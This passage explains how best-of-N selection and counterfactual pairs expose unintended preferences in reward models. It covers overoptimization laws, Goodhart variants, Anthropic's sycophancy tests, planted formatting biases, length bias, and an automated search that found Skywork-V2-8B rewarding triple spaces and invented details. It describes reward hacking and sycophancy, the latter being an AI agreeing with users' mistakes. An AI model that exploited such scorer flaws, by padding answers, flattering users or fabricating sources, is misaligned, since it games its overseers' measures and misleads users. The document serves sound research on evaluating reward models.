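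With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which best-of-N reaches at about N = 147. The gain is already 0.90 at N = 16, and it drops to 0.66 by N = 60,000. The decline is slow because KL grows slowly with N.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula before they collected the results up to N = 60,000, and it predicted those results well too. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

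Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies of any size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Using four times as much data improved the results, but training four times on the same data did not. When the researchers used a base policy with 6 billion parameters, it started with better answers and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

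### Best-of-N compared with reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, a different formula fitted the gold score:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The formula's slope is α − β − β log d, so the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. The formula cannot hold for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches 0.

Reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-N because each training step starts from an already changed policy. Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL. Reinforcement learning at first gained less gold score for a given rise in proxy score, but its gold score eventually peaked higher than that of best-of-N.

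In these experiments, adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, whatever the size of the penalty. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's verdicts as the reference. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these verdicts well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so a good fit to either curve is weak evidence about why the target declines.

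The curves are also averages over many prompts, and single prompts behave less regularly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter proxy returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55.

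So the gold model rated the pothole above the usual answer, the sponge. Within the experiment this doesn't count as an error, because the gold score defines the target. An examiner who used the same model as a reference for a real scorer would repeat the mistake. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people want. They give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

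### How comparison data limits the gain

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design with newer and larger models to find out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of training data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and ran best-of-N up to N = 8,192.

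They first proved an upper bound on the average gain in gold score, for a simplified model in which gold scores are independent and normally distributed:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The value of p therefore reflects how well data from one prompt carries over to another.

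The bound combines a limit from the divergence with a limit from the data. The best of n independent normal draws is on average about σ√(2 log n) above the mean. A divergence of K nats corresponds to choosing among roughly e^K outputs, so the first limit is about σ√(2K). For the second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the gain can't be much greater than the gain from picking the best of those 2pM.

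The second limit rises very slowly with the amount of data. If p is 0.01, the gain can be at most 2.3σ with 600 comparisons and 4.2σ with 300,000, so five hundred times as much data does not quite double the limit. The permitted divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

In the experiments, the highest gold score for each proxy closely followed the square root of log M. With clean labels, this formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation between proxies. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones, it accounted for 95 to 96%. Growth proportional to M or its square root fitted far worse. But for the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this particular formula.

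The 2026 bound agrees with the 2022 formula on the initial rise, since a gain proportional to √K is also proportional to d. It adds a rule for the effect of data, which Gao and colleagues had found harder to describe than the effect of model size. After the peak, the 2022 formula describes a decline, whereas the 2026 bound levels off and does not predict how far the gold score will fall. Aouad and colleagues approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting existing samples, and have not yet tested the law with human preferences or by training a policy.

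### When the gap is only noise

Noise can make the gold score lag behind the proxy's score even when the proxy has no unintended preference. For example, if the proxy's score is the target plus independent noise, both normally distributed with a variance of 1, the score has a variance of 2. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so best-of-16 raises the proxy's score by an average of 1.77 × √2, or 2.5. The target supplies half of the variance and therefore half of the gain, 1.25. The other half comes from noise, and the proxy rewards no identifiable feature more than the target warrants.

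Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this regressional Goodhart, one of four ways in which optimisation can separate a measure from its goal:

- Regressional: selecting for a high measure also selects for the error in it. Any imperfect measure has this problem.
- Extremal: selection reaches cases where the usual relation no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its design allows, for example.
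- Causal: someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between the measure and the goal, as when a teacher changes pupils' grades without teaching them anything.
- Adversarial: an agent with different goals exploits the fact that others rely on the measure.

Best-of-N only chooses among existing outputs, so in this scheme its effects are regressional or extremal. A writer who pads an answer because a scorer rewards length produces a causal effect. Gao and colleagues use "causal" more loosely, to include selection for length. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and they warn that their formulas may fail for models that can.

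If normally distributed noise were the only problem, the target would keep rising as long as the score did. The 2022 gold scores fell, so noise alone cannot fully explain them. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal effects, in which selection favours outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on, such as answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

But a decline can occur even if the scorer doesn't reward a particular feature. If the noise in its scores has a heavy tail, the highest scores are mostly large errors, and the winners' average target value can fall back towards the base policy's. An examiner who sees a gap or a decline knows that something is wrong with the scorer, but still has to find out what.

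Training several reward models from different random seeds helps to separate noise from preference. Averaging their scores tends to cancel errors peculiar to one model but keeps any preference that all the models share. Eisenstein and colleagues found that such averaging reduced overoptimisation but left several faults in place, because every model in the group made similar errors. Agreement between seeds shows only that a preference is systematic, so the examiner still needs a reference to decide whether it is unintended.

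Comparing the scorer's winners directly with the reference's can be misleading. Suppose that spelling mistakes occur in one in five outputs from the lower half by quality and in no others, so the base rate is 10%. A perfect reference with N = 16 almost never selects an output from the lower half, so about 0.0003% of its winners have spelling mistakes. For the noisy scorer in the example above, 1 winner in 17 comes from the lower half, so 1.2% of winners have mistakes. That is thousands of times the reference's rate, even though the scorer has no preference for spelling mistakes and only removes bad outputs less reliably.

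The examiner should instead compare outputs that the reference rates equally and check whether those with the feature score higher. This works if the reference is accurate, but random errors in its ratings can make a scorer seem to have a preference it lacks. Suppose that detailed answers are one point better than brief ones on average, and that true quality has a variance of 1 within each group. If the reference adds noise of the same variance, a detailed answer is still better than a brief one with the same rating by half a point on average. Even a perfect scorer would seem to overrate detail by that amount. Averaging three independent ratings of each answer reduces the false difference to a quarter of a point.

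## What best-of-N has exposed in reward models

The clearest early use of best-of-N to examine a scorer is in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), in which researchers at Anthropic tested the reward model used to train Claude 2. They found that five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all tended to adapt their answers to what the user seemed to believe. All five had been trained using human feedback, so the researchers suspected that reward models were encouraging sycophancy. Claude 2 is long out of date, but the design of the test is still worth studying in detail.

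### Sycophancy in the reward model behind Claude 2

The reward model had learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. The base policy was a version of Claude 1.3 trained only for helpfulness. The researchers drew 32 responses to each prompt and had the reward model pick the best of N, with N doubling from 1 to 32. They then measured three forms of sycophancy in the winners:

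- Feedback sycophancy: the user asks for comments on an argument and adds that they like it or dislike it. The measure is how much more often a liked argument gets warmer comments than a disliked one.
- Answer sycophancy: the user asks a factual question and tentatively suggests or rules out an answer. The measure is the resulting change in accuracy.
- Mimicry sycophancy: the user asks for an analysis of a famous poem but names the wrong poet. The measure is how often the response repeats the wrong name without giving the right one.

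For their reference judgement, the researchers used the same reward model but placed a short exchange before each conversation. In the version for poems, the user asks for an honest analysis that ignores any mistakes the user makes, and the assistant agrees. The reward model then scores the response as part of this longer conversation, in which flattery would break the assistant's promise.

The ordinary reward model consistently selected more sycophantic responses than this corrected version did. But answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as N grew, even with the ordinary reward model. An examiner who saw only those two trends would have concluded that the reward model discouraged sycophancy.

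### Why the comparison matters more than the trend

Agreement with a user's mistake can become rarer among the winners even if the scorer overrates it, as with the polite closing sentence described earlier. Suppose half of the base policy's replies agree with the mistake and half correct it. A scorer gives each reply between 0 and 10 points for general quality, spread evenly over that range in both groups, and adds two points for a correction. A flawed version also adds one point for agreement. The table shows the share of winners that agree with the mistake.

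| N | Flawed scorer | Corrected scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 33% | 22% |
| 32 | 10% | 2% |

Agreement falls with both scorers, but at N = 32 the flawed one selects agreement more than five times as often. The trend depends on everything the scorer rewards and on which features occur together in the base policy's replies. The gap between the columns depends only on the extra point, because everything else is the same. The real experiment also used the same prompts, base policy and values of N for both scorers.

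A rising trend would be just as ambiguous, because agreement may only accompany something else that the scorer rewards. The trend can also change with the optimisation method. For example, mimicry sycophancy rose when Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning against the same reward model.

Comparing the winners of two scorers can mislead if one is much noisier than the other, though that is less of a worry here because both are the same network. Best-of-N on these prompts also can't distinguish a reward for agreement from too small a reward for truth, because a scorer that gave one point for a correction and nothing for agreement would rank the replies exactly as the flawed scorer does. Both count as an unintended preference, since both make false agreement score too high relative to correction, but they need different repairs. An examiner could tell them apart using prompts where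 the user is right and where only a reward for agreement would raise the score of agreeing replies.

The added exchange may also change more than how the reward model scores agreement. For example, it might lead the model to favour blunt replies, and part of the gap would then reflect a new preference in the corrected version. The poem task partly guards against this problem because the poet's name is a known fact, so winners that repeat the wrong name less often are better in that respect, whatever else the exchange changed. If the exchange removed only part of the original preference, the gap understates that preference's effect.

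### The test on 266 misconceptions

The responses in the first experiment were sycophantic only when the base policy happened to write them that way. Sharma and colleagues also wanted to know how the reward model would score false replies written to convince, so they collected 266 misconceptions from GPT-4, a benchmark and a podcast about health fads. They sorted these into eight levels of difficulty by how likely Claude 2 rated each claim to be true. The easiest level includes the claim that sound can travel through a vacuum, and the hardest includes the claim that the sun is yellow when viewed from space.

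The researchers prepared three kinds of reply to a user who states the misconception:

- A plain correction is a single sentence such as "I don't think that's right."
- A helpful correction is a paragraph explaining why the claim is wrong.
- A sycophantic reply is a persuasive paragraph in favour of the claim. A language model instructed to deceive wrote 4,096 candidates, and an older reward model picked the best.

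The Claude 2 reward model scored sycophantic replies above plain corrections 95% of the time. It usually scored helpful corrections above sycophantic replies, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

The 95% figure is weak evidence of sycophancy because it comes from comparing a polished paragraph with one short sentence. A reward model that rewarded only detail could produce the same result. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison between two paragraphs, but only the sycophantic one had been selected as the best of 4,096 candidates. It therefore measures how the reward model scores unusually persuasive falsehoods.

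Any true claims mistakenly listed as misconceptions would probably be in the hardest level, because that is where the researchers put claims that Claude 2 rated as likely to be true. They acknowledge that some of their claims may be factual. One of the hardest is that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, which a careful reader might not call a misconception.

Five crowd-workers, who were not allowed to look anything up, also judged each pair of helpful and sycophantic replies. They tended to prefer the helpful corrections, but less reliably as the difficulty rose. Ratings collected this way would therefore be a poor reference for the hardest items, because some of the same replies fool both the raters and the reward model.

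In the last part of the test, three scorers each chose from 4,096 responses per misconception, all generated by the model instructed to be sycophantic. The scorers were the ordinary reward model, a version of it with an added request for factual accuracy, and an oracle that always selects a truthful response if there is one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the ordinary reward model's selections were sycophantic, compared with about 25% of the oracle's.

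The base policy sets the oracle's 25% limit. For those misconceptions, none of the 4,096 responses clearly refuted the claim, so no scorer could have selected a refutation. For the other 75%, at least one response clearly refuted the claim, and the ordinary reward model selected a clear refutation for about a third of those.

That doesn't mean the reward model favoured falsehood in the other two thirds. The oracle would pick a single garbled refutation over 4,095 fluent falsehoods, but a scorer that rewards both truth and clarity might reasonably pick one of the falsehoods. The corrected reward model is a better reference in this respect. Averaged over all the misconceptions, its selections were only somewhat less sycophantic than the ordinary model's. The added request may have removed only part of the preference, or good refutations may have been rare among the candidates. Counting the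 refutations in each pool and rating their quality would help decide between these explanations.

### Bold text and lists

The researchers in the sycophancy experiments did not know exactly how their two scorers differed. Planting a preference in the training data gives an experimenter more control. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this with formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. They took about 71,600 comparisons from the public UltraFeedback dataset, removed examples with bold text or lists, and trained a baseline reward model on the rest. They then trained further reward models on the same data plus a small number of extra pairs in which only the preferred response had the formatting.

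To measure the result, they built 200 counterfactual pairs for each format by removing only the formatting from responses that used it. The table shows how often each reward model scored the formatted version higher. In the middle two rows, the bold and list figures come from separate reward models.

| Extra training pairs | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 57.5% | 51% |
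| 0.14% of the data | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.70% of the data | 88% | 77.5% |
| 0.70% bold and 1.40% lists | 83% | 80% |

About 100 pairs, a share of 0.14%, were enough to raise the win rate for lists by 20 points. Bold text needed more pairs, but about 500 raised its win rate to 88%.

Zhang and colleagues then ran best-of-N with these reward models, using Meta's Llama 3 8B as the base policy and N up to 256. With the reward model trained on both kinds of extra pair, the share of selected responses containing bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as N grew, and the share containing lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

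Bold text and lists also became more common when the baseline reward model made the selection, though the increases were typically smaller. As with sycophancy, the trend for one scorer is therefore not enough to show what the planted preference did. In counterfactual pairs that compared a list with the same text without one, the baseline reward model had almost no preference, with the list winning 51% of the time. Yet selecting on its scores still produced more lists. The most likely explanation is that responses with lists tend to have something else that the reward model scores highly, such as more complete coverage of the question.

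The reward model with both planted preferences shows the opposite mismatch. It scored the bold version higher in 83% of counterfactual pairs, but selecting the best of 256 raised the share of bold responses by only nine percentage points. A win rate measures how consistently a scorer prefers a feature, not how much the feature adds to the score. If bold text adds a tenth of a point, the bold version will win nearly every comparison between otherwise identical responses, but so small a bonus will seldom decide which ordinary candidate wins, because ordinary candidates differ in many other ways.

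If scores are normally distributed and 42.8% of responses to every prompt contain bold text, the planted preference would need to add roughly 0.13 standard deviations to the score of a bolded response to raise the share to 51.9% at N = 256. The true bonus is probably larger, because on some prompts the base policy always or never uses bold text, and selection can't change the rate there. An examiner needs both the counterfactual pairs and the best-of-N curve to know how much a preference matters.

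The researchers also gave the counterfactual pairs to reward models that others had published. Three of them show how much the preferences vary:

| Reward model | Bold version wins | List version wins | Emoji version wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |

OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further to remove several known biases, but not those for formatting. It has a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX and a stronger one for lists. FsfairX also rates a response lower in 85% of cases if it contains emojis, which could be another unintended preference if the target is neutral on them.

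Zhang and colleagues treat a 50% win rate as the mark of an unbiased reward model, which is reasonable if the model is meant to judge content alone. But some text is easier to read with bold headings or lists, and human voters favoured both formats in the preference data the researchers examined. A reward model meant to predict those votes should favour them to some extent, so a win rate above 50% shows a preference but not how much of it is unintended.

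### Longer answers

Length is harder to test than formatting because shortening an answer substantially removes content. A reward model is also likely to learn to favour longer answers. In the data that Zhang and colleagues compiled from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' responses, the preferred responses averaged 192 words and the others 160. In a set of comparisons that GPT-4 judged, the averages were 325 and 239 words.

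In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied reward models trained on three public preference datasets and the effects of optimising against such models. People had credited reinforcement learning from human feedback with making language models more helpful, but it had also repeatedly made their answers longer. Singhal and colleagues conclude that optimising for length accounts for a significant part of the reported improvement in question answering, summarisation and dialogue. This evidence comes from training rather than best-of-N, but it suggests that the reward models score longer answers higher, which would also lead best-of-N to select them.

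For length, the covariance formula can take a simple form. If the scores and lengths of the responses to a prompt are jointly normal, best-of-N makes the average winner longer by

ρ × σ × m

where ρ is the correlation between score and length, σ is the standard deviation of the lengths, and m is the average of the highest of N standard normal draws. Suppose the correlation is 0.4 and the lengths have a standard deviation of 60 words. At N = 16, where m is 1.77, the average winner is then about 42 words longer than an average response. A modest correlation is enough to make a visible difference.

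As with confident wording in the quiz example, the increase alone doesn't show whether the reward model rewards the extra words or the information they carry. The examiner can test this by making counterfactual pairs, padding answers with words that add no information.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, still describe reward models as often mistaking wordiness for quality. They propose using the same idea as the padded pairs to fix this, by training on counterfactual examples designed to separate content quality from length.

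### Newer reward models and the data behind them

Shapira and colleagues found that newer public reward models still favour agreement with a user's mistake on a minority of prompts. This helps to explain the mixed trends from 2023. If selection increases agreement on one group of prompts and reduces it on a larger group, the overall rate can fall while the preference remains in the smaller group. An examiner should therefore check separate groups of prompts as well as the average. Current reward models also have faults that nobody was looking for in 2023, such as a Skywork model's preference for redundant spaces and invented details.

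Sharma and colleagues tested whether the human choices used to train reward models favour agreement with the user. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, on 23 features such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement. They fitted a statistical model to predict from these features which response people had preferred. Agreement was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the chance of a response being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful responses when the other features were equal.

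Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, return to this dataset and add two others. They treat agreement as a fault only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification, so they used a language model to classify how valid each claim was and how far each response endorsed it. In a check on 299 examples, this grader matched the majority of human labels 92% of the time. The table shows how the preferred response compared with the rejected one.

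| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

In all three datasets, people chose the more agreeable response somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, but ties were the most common result. The gap was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries.

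The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, as with valid factual claims. However, on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, while in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable response. We should therefore expect reward models to treat agreement differently depending on which of these datasets they were trained on.

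Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train reward models on the data, so they could not test this. They also point out that the labels in a dataset full of valid claims could favour agreement for good reasons and still teach a reward model to reward agreement in general. Best-of-N on prompts with invalid claims could reveal that error, which a count of the labels would miss because the error arises when the reward model generalises.

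The same researchers tested how an automated judge's instructions affect the model it trains. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one set of grading instructions that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. The prompt to Opus did not mention sycophancy, but some of the instructions encouraged it. The set emphasising supportiveness, for example, told the judge to penalise responses that "challenge the user's position."

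The researchers trained copies of a small Llama model with each set of instructions. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and each is rewarded according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases when the judge emphasised the value and in 36.9% when it emphasised the opposite. The gap had the same sign for all 20 values, and it grew during training:

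| Training steps | Gap in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 points |
| 250 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 |

The design resembles the 2023 experiment but varies training steps instead of N. Two versions of a judge guide training from the same base policy, and the difference between the results grows as optimisation gets stronger. Part of the final gap arises because one judge's instructions actively discouraged the values. A judge with neutral instructions led to 37.9% inappropriate agreement, so emphasising the values added only about two points. When the researchers drew 20 values at random instead, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that well-meant instructions can encourage sycophancy, but it does not estimate how often they do.

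Sycophancy in a chatbot does not prove that its reward model favours sycophancy, so an examiner has to test the reward model itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven points across 14 finished models, with no further training or selection.

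## From selected outputs to a named and tested feature

The experiments on sycophancy, bold text and length each began with a suspicion about one feature. An examiner with no such suspicion has only high-scoring and low-scoring outputs, and must first describe what the high-scoring ones have in common. They will share many features, so the description is only a hypothesis, which the examiner then tests with counterfactual pairs.

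Wang and colleagues automated both steps in the work that uncovered the redundant spaces. They examined Skywork-V2-8B, an openly available reward model with 8 billion parameters, and presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Their method needs only the model's scores, so it would also work on a scorer whose internals are secret.

### Proposing a name

The search covers one topic at a time, because a scorer may favour a feature in answers to one kind of request but not others. Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics, such as requests for a how-to guide or questions about events that never happened, and used language models to expand each into a set of prompts. Six open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answered the prompts, and Skywork-V2-8B scored the answers.

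A language model then reads several answers to the same prompt, with their scores, and lists features that might explain the ranking. The researchers leave reward models and their faults out of its instructions, because it might otherwise repeat biases described in its training data. They also invert the scores, so that the highest-scoring answers appear to be the worst, and ask what those answers have in common, hoping to draw out flaws rather than virtues. Merging near-duplicates leaves up to 64 candidate features per topic.

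Other methods also turn outputs into descriptions. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model that reads a prompt and two responses, one of which the reward model scored higher, and writes short descriptions of behaviour that might account for the difference in score. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model write each candidate description as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.

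Code that checks for a feature gives the same answer every time and takes almost no compute to run on a whole dataset. Language models make mistakes at this task. In a test by Ravuru and Srivastava, Qwen3-32B agreed with the code 99.5% of the time on simple features but only 84.8% of the time on combined conditions. A line of code can count list items but can't recognise flattery or an invented source. Code is therefore the better choice for checking layout and wording, but features that depend on meaning need a language model, despite its errors.

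### Measuring the effect with counterfactual pairs

For each candidate feature A, Wang and colleagues make counterfactual pairs and calculate two averages:

R(A) = E[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)]

J(A) = E[j(x, y₁, y₀)]

Here x is a prompt, y₁ is a response with the feature, and y₀ is the same response without it. E is the average over prompts and pairs, and r is the reward model's score. The reference judgement, j, comes from an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is 1 if the judge picks the version with the feature, 0 if it picks the other version, and 0.5 for a tie. The researchers call a feature a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5.

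Suppose adding a feature to four responses changes their scores by +2, +1, −0.5 and +1.5. R(A) is then 1.0. If the judge picks the version without the feature three times and declares one tie, J(A) is 0.125 and the feature counts as a bias.

This rule is stricter than the definition of an unintended preference, which requires only that the scorer rates a feature higher than the target warrants. Ending an answer to a programming question with "Hope this helps!" raised the score by about 0.9, but the judge's win rate for it was exactly 0.50. A phrase that doesn't improve an answer shouldn't raise its score, so this is also an unintended preference. It fails the rule because the judge didn't prefer answers without the phrase.

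An examiner could instead compare the average score of all responses that have a feature with the average of those that lack it. Wang and colleagues rejected this definition because some features are too rare in ordinary samples. The difference in averages would also include the effects of whatever else tends to occur with the feature.

To make the pairs, the researchers gave a language model a response and told it to add the feature with as few changes as possible, keep the length and style roughly the same, and leave any mistakes alone. Most sampled responses lacked the features under test, so the researchers saved money by using the original response as y₀ and having the model write only y₁.

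They first tried the method on formatting, which Zhang and colleagues had already studied in other reward models. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, bold text raised the Skywork score by 0.39 on average, lists made almost no difference (+0.02), and emojis lowered it by 2.20. On 64 requests for how-to guides, however, lists raised the score by 2.30, an effect that testing only on the broad mixture would have missed. But a list may simply be the better format for a how-to guide.

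### Several rounds of variation and selection

The researchers refine the first list of candidates over five rounds. In each round, they test every candidate on a new batch of prompts and discard some of those with the lowest R(A) and some with the highest J(A). From the rest, they keep the candidates on or near the Pareto frontier, the set that no other candidate beats on both measures. A language model then writes four variations of each survivor for the next round. After the fifth round, ten candidates remain for each topic.

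The preference for triple spaces came out of this process by an odd route. Among the sampled answers to questions about politics was one with a typing error, and the language model proposed typing errors as a feature. The variations led from there to spacing:

| Round | Feature | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
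| 2 | Wider gaps between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces instead of single ones | +0.41 | 0.03 |

Typing errors and repeated words lowered the score, so the original hypothesis was wrong. These candidates survived because each round discards at most 40% of candidates for a low R(A), and a low J(A) also helps a candidate stay on the frontier. Repeated words had a J(A) of 0, the lowest possible win rate, so no other candidate could beat them on both measures. A search that required a positive R(A) in every round would have discarded these candidates at the start.

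Wang and colleagues also tested whether repeated rounds improved the results. They compared searches with five rounds, three rounds and one round, each testing 320 candidates in total. The single-round search applies best-of-N to hypotheses instead of outputs, by writing many, testing each once and keeping the best. Five rounds gave the best results, followed by three and then one, on a measure that adds up the strength of the biases found and gives less credit for similar ones.

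The evidence for this ranking is thin. The researchers ran each version only once, to limit costs, and only 6 of the 20 topics produced any biases to compare. The longer searches also retest surviving candidates on new prompts, so part of their advantage may come from dropping candidates that had scored well by chance, rather than from improving the wording.

A further experiment checked what the proposing step misses. The researchers planted a preference by adding a bonus to a reward model's scores whenever a response had a certain feature, along with random noise. The three features were an opening such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. The language model often named the right feature even when the bonus was tiny compared with the noise, so it was evidently not relying on the scores alone. This makes the later tests more important.

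The feature's frequency in the sampled responses mattered much more. The language model succeeded most often when many responses had the feature and many did not, and rarely when almost all or almost none had it. Best-of-N selection has the same weakness. A feature that appears in no sample can only enter the search later, as a variation of something else. The experiment had only ten trials per condition and covered only the first step, so it doesn't show how often the full search reaches such features.

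### What the search found in Skywork-V2-8B

Seventeen candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics, passed all the filters. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of them had statistically significant effects for both the reward model and the judge. Three language models wrote the edits for this test, and the table gives the lowest and highest results across the three models.

| Feature | Topic | R(A) | J(A) |
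|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes a named official without a source | Made-up events | 1.10 to 1.29 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| Explains terms in brackets | AI consciousness | 1.47 to 2.16 | 0.26 to 0.39 |
| Claims to learn continuously | AI consciousness | 0.57 to 0.95 | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Opens by claiming to be objective | Political opinions | 1.16 to 1.33 | 0.36 to 0.41 |
| Triple spaces | Political opinions | 1.00 to 1.27 | 0.02 |
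| Praises vigilance as responsible scepticism | Conspiracy theories | 0.24 to 1.05 | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| Suggests professional help if distressed | Conspiracy theories | 2.46 to 3.20 | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Encourages the user to gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | −0.17 to 2.08 | 0.11 to 0.55 |
| Adds a checklist for reporting the behaviour | Unethical requests | 0.58 to 2.07 | 0.12 to 0.33 |
| Describes mistakes that get people caught | Unethical requests | 0.12 to 1.87 | 0.21 to 0.57 |

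Seven of the ten features appeared in 6% or fewer of the ordinary sampled responses, and triple spaces appeared in none. Best-of-N sampling from the same six models would therefore have had few or no responses with these features to select.

Triple spaces are the clearest fault, because the judge picked the spaced version only 2% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gain of 1.2 points means the reward model predicts a 77% chance that people prefer the spaced version. But the effect depends on the topic. Triple spaces raised the average score in 13 of the 20 topics and lowered it in 7, with changes ranging from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. Someone who tested only emails and code would have concluded that the reward model penalises extra spaces.

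Other rows are more debatable. Someone who asks about a conspiracy theory may find a mention of mental health professionals patronising, or may welcome it. The low win rate means that the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually picks the version without the mention. It does not establish whether Skywork's makers would call their model's preference unintended.

The quotation feature led the researchers to a broader one. A user had asked whether a video game update secretly let PlayStation 5 and PC owners play together. The original answer said that it couldn't verify this, and the rewriter added an invented quotation from the game's developer, "No crossplay changes". The researchers suspected that the reward model favoured invented details in general, not only quotations, so they wrote a new description by hand and tested it the same way. The description asked for specific false details that are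 not obviously wrong. It raised the score by 2.52 on average, while the judge's win rate was 0.156.

That effect is about twice as large as that of the quotations. The sentence an automated search produces may therefore describe one case of a wider preference, or something that merely resembles that preference. An examiner should read the pairs and test broader and narrower versions before reporting what the scorer rewards.

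### Guarding against chance

Testing hundreds of hypotheses will turn up some that look good by luck, which is regressional Goodhart again, with hypotheses in place of outputs. If none of 320 candidates had any effect, and their errors were independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate would still average about 2.9 standard errors above zero.

Testing on new prompts is the simplest protection against chance findings, because luck on one set of prompts doesn't carry over to another. Wang and colleagues searched on one set, filtered the surviving candidates on a second, and settled on a final list of 17 before using the third. Seven of the 17 failed on the third set, though its stricter standard may explain some of those failures.

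The researchers also corrected for testing 17 candidate features. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the feature has no effect. If none of the 17 features had an effect, at least one would still pass a threshold of 0.01 about 16% of the time. The Bonferroni correction keeps that risk below 1% by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested a longer list. For one dataset they ran 516 tests, checking 172 features against three possible labels. About 26 of these tests would pass at the 0.05 level by chance if no feature had a real effect. They used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those that pass, and then repeated the tests on data they had set aside. This procedure is less strict than the Bonferroni correction and misses fewer real effects, which makes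 it a better choice for a list that will be tested further but a worse one for a final report.

Using several rewriters protects against a different error, in which one model's habits produce the effect. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. To require evidence from at least two of them, they ignored the smallest of the three p-values and doubled the middle one before applying the correction. The middle value therefore had to be below 0.01/34, or about 0.0003, for the corrected value to stay below 0.01.

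One rejected candidate shows why this was necessary. For requests about TikTok videos, replacing short bullet points with long ones raised the score by 6.37 when one rewriter made the edits, but by only 0.99 and 0.27 when the other two did. Its average of 2.5 would have made it one of the strongest biases on the list.

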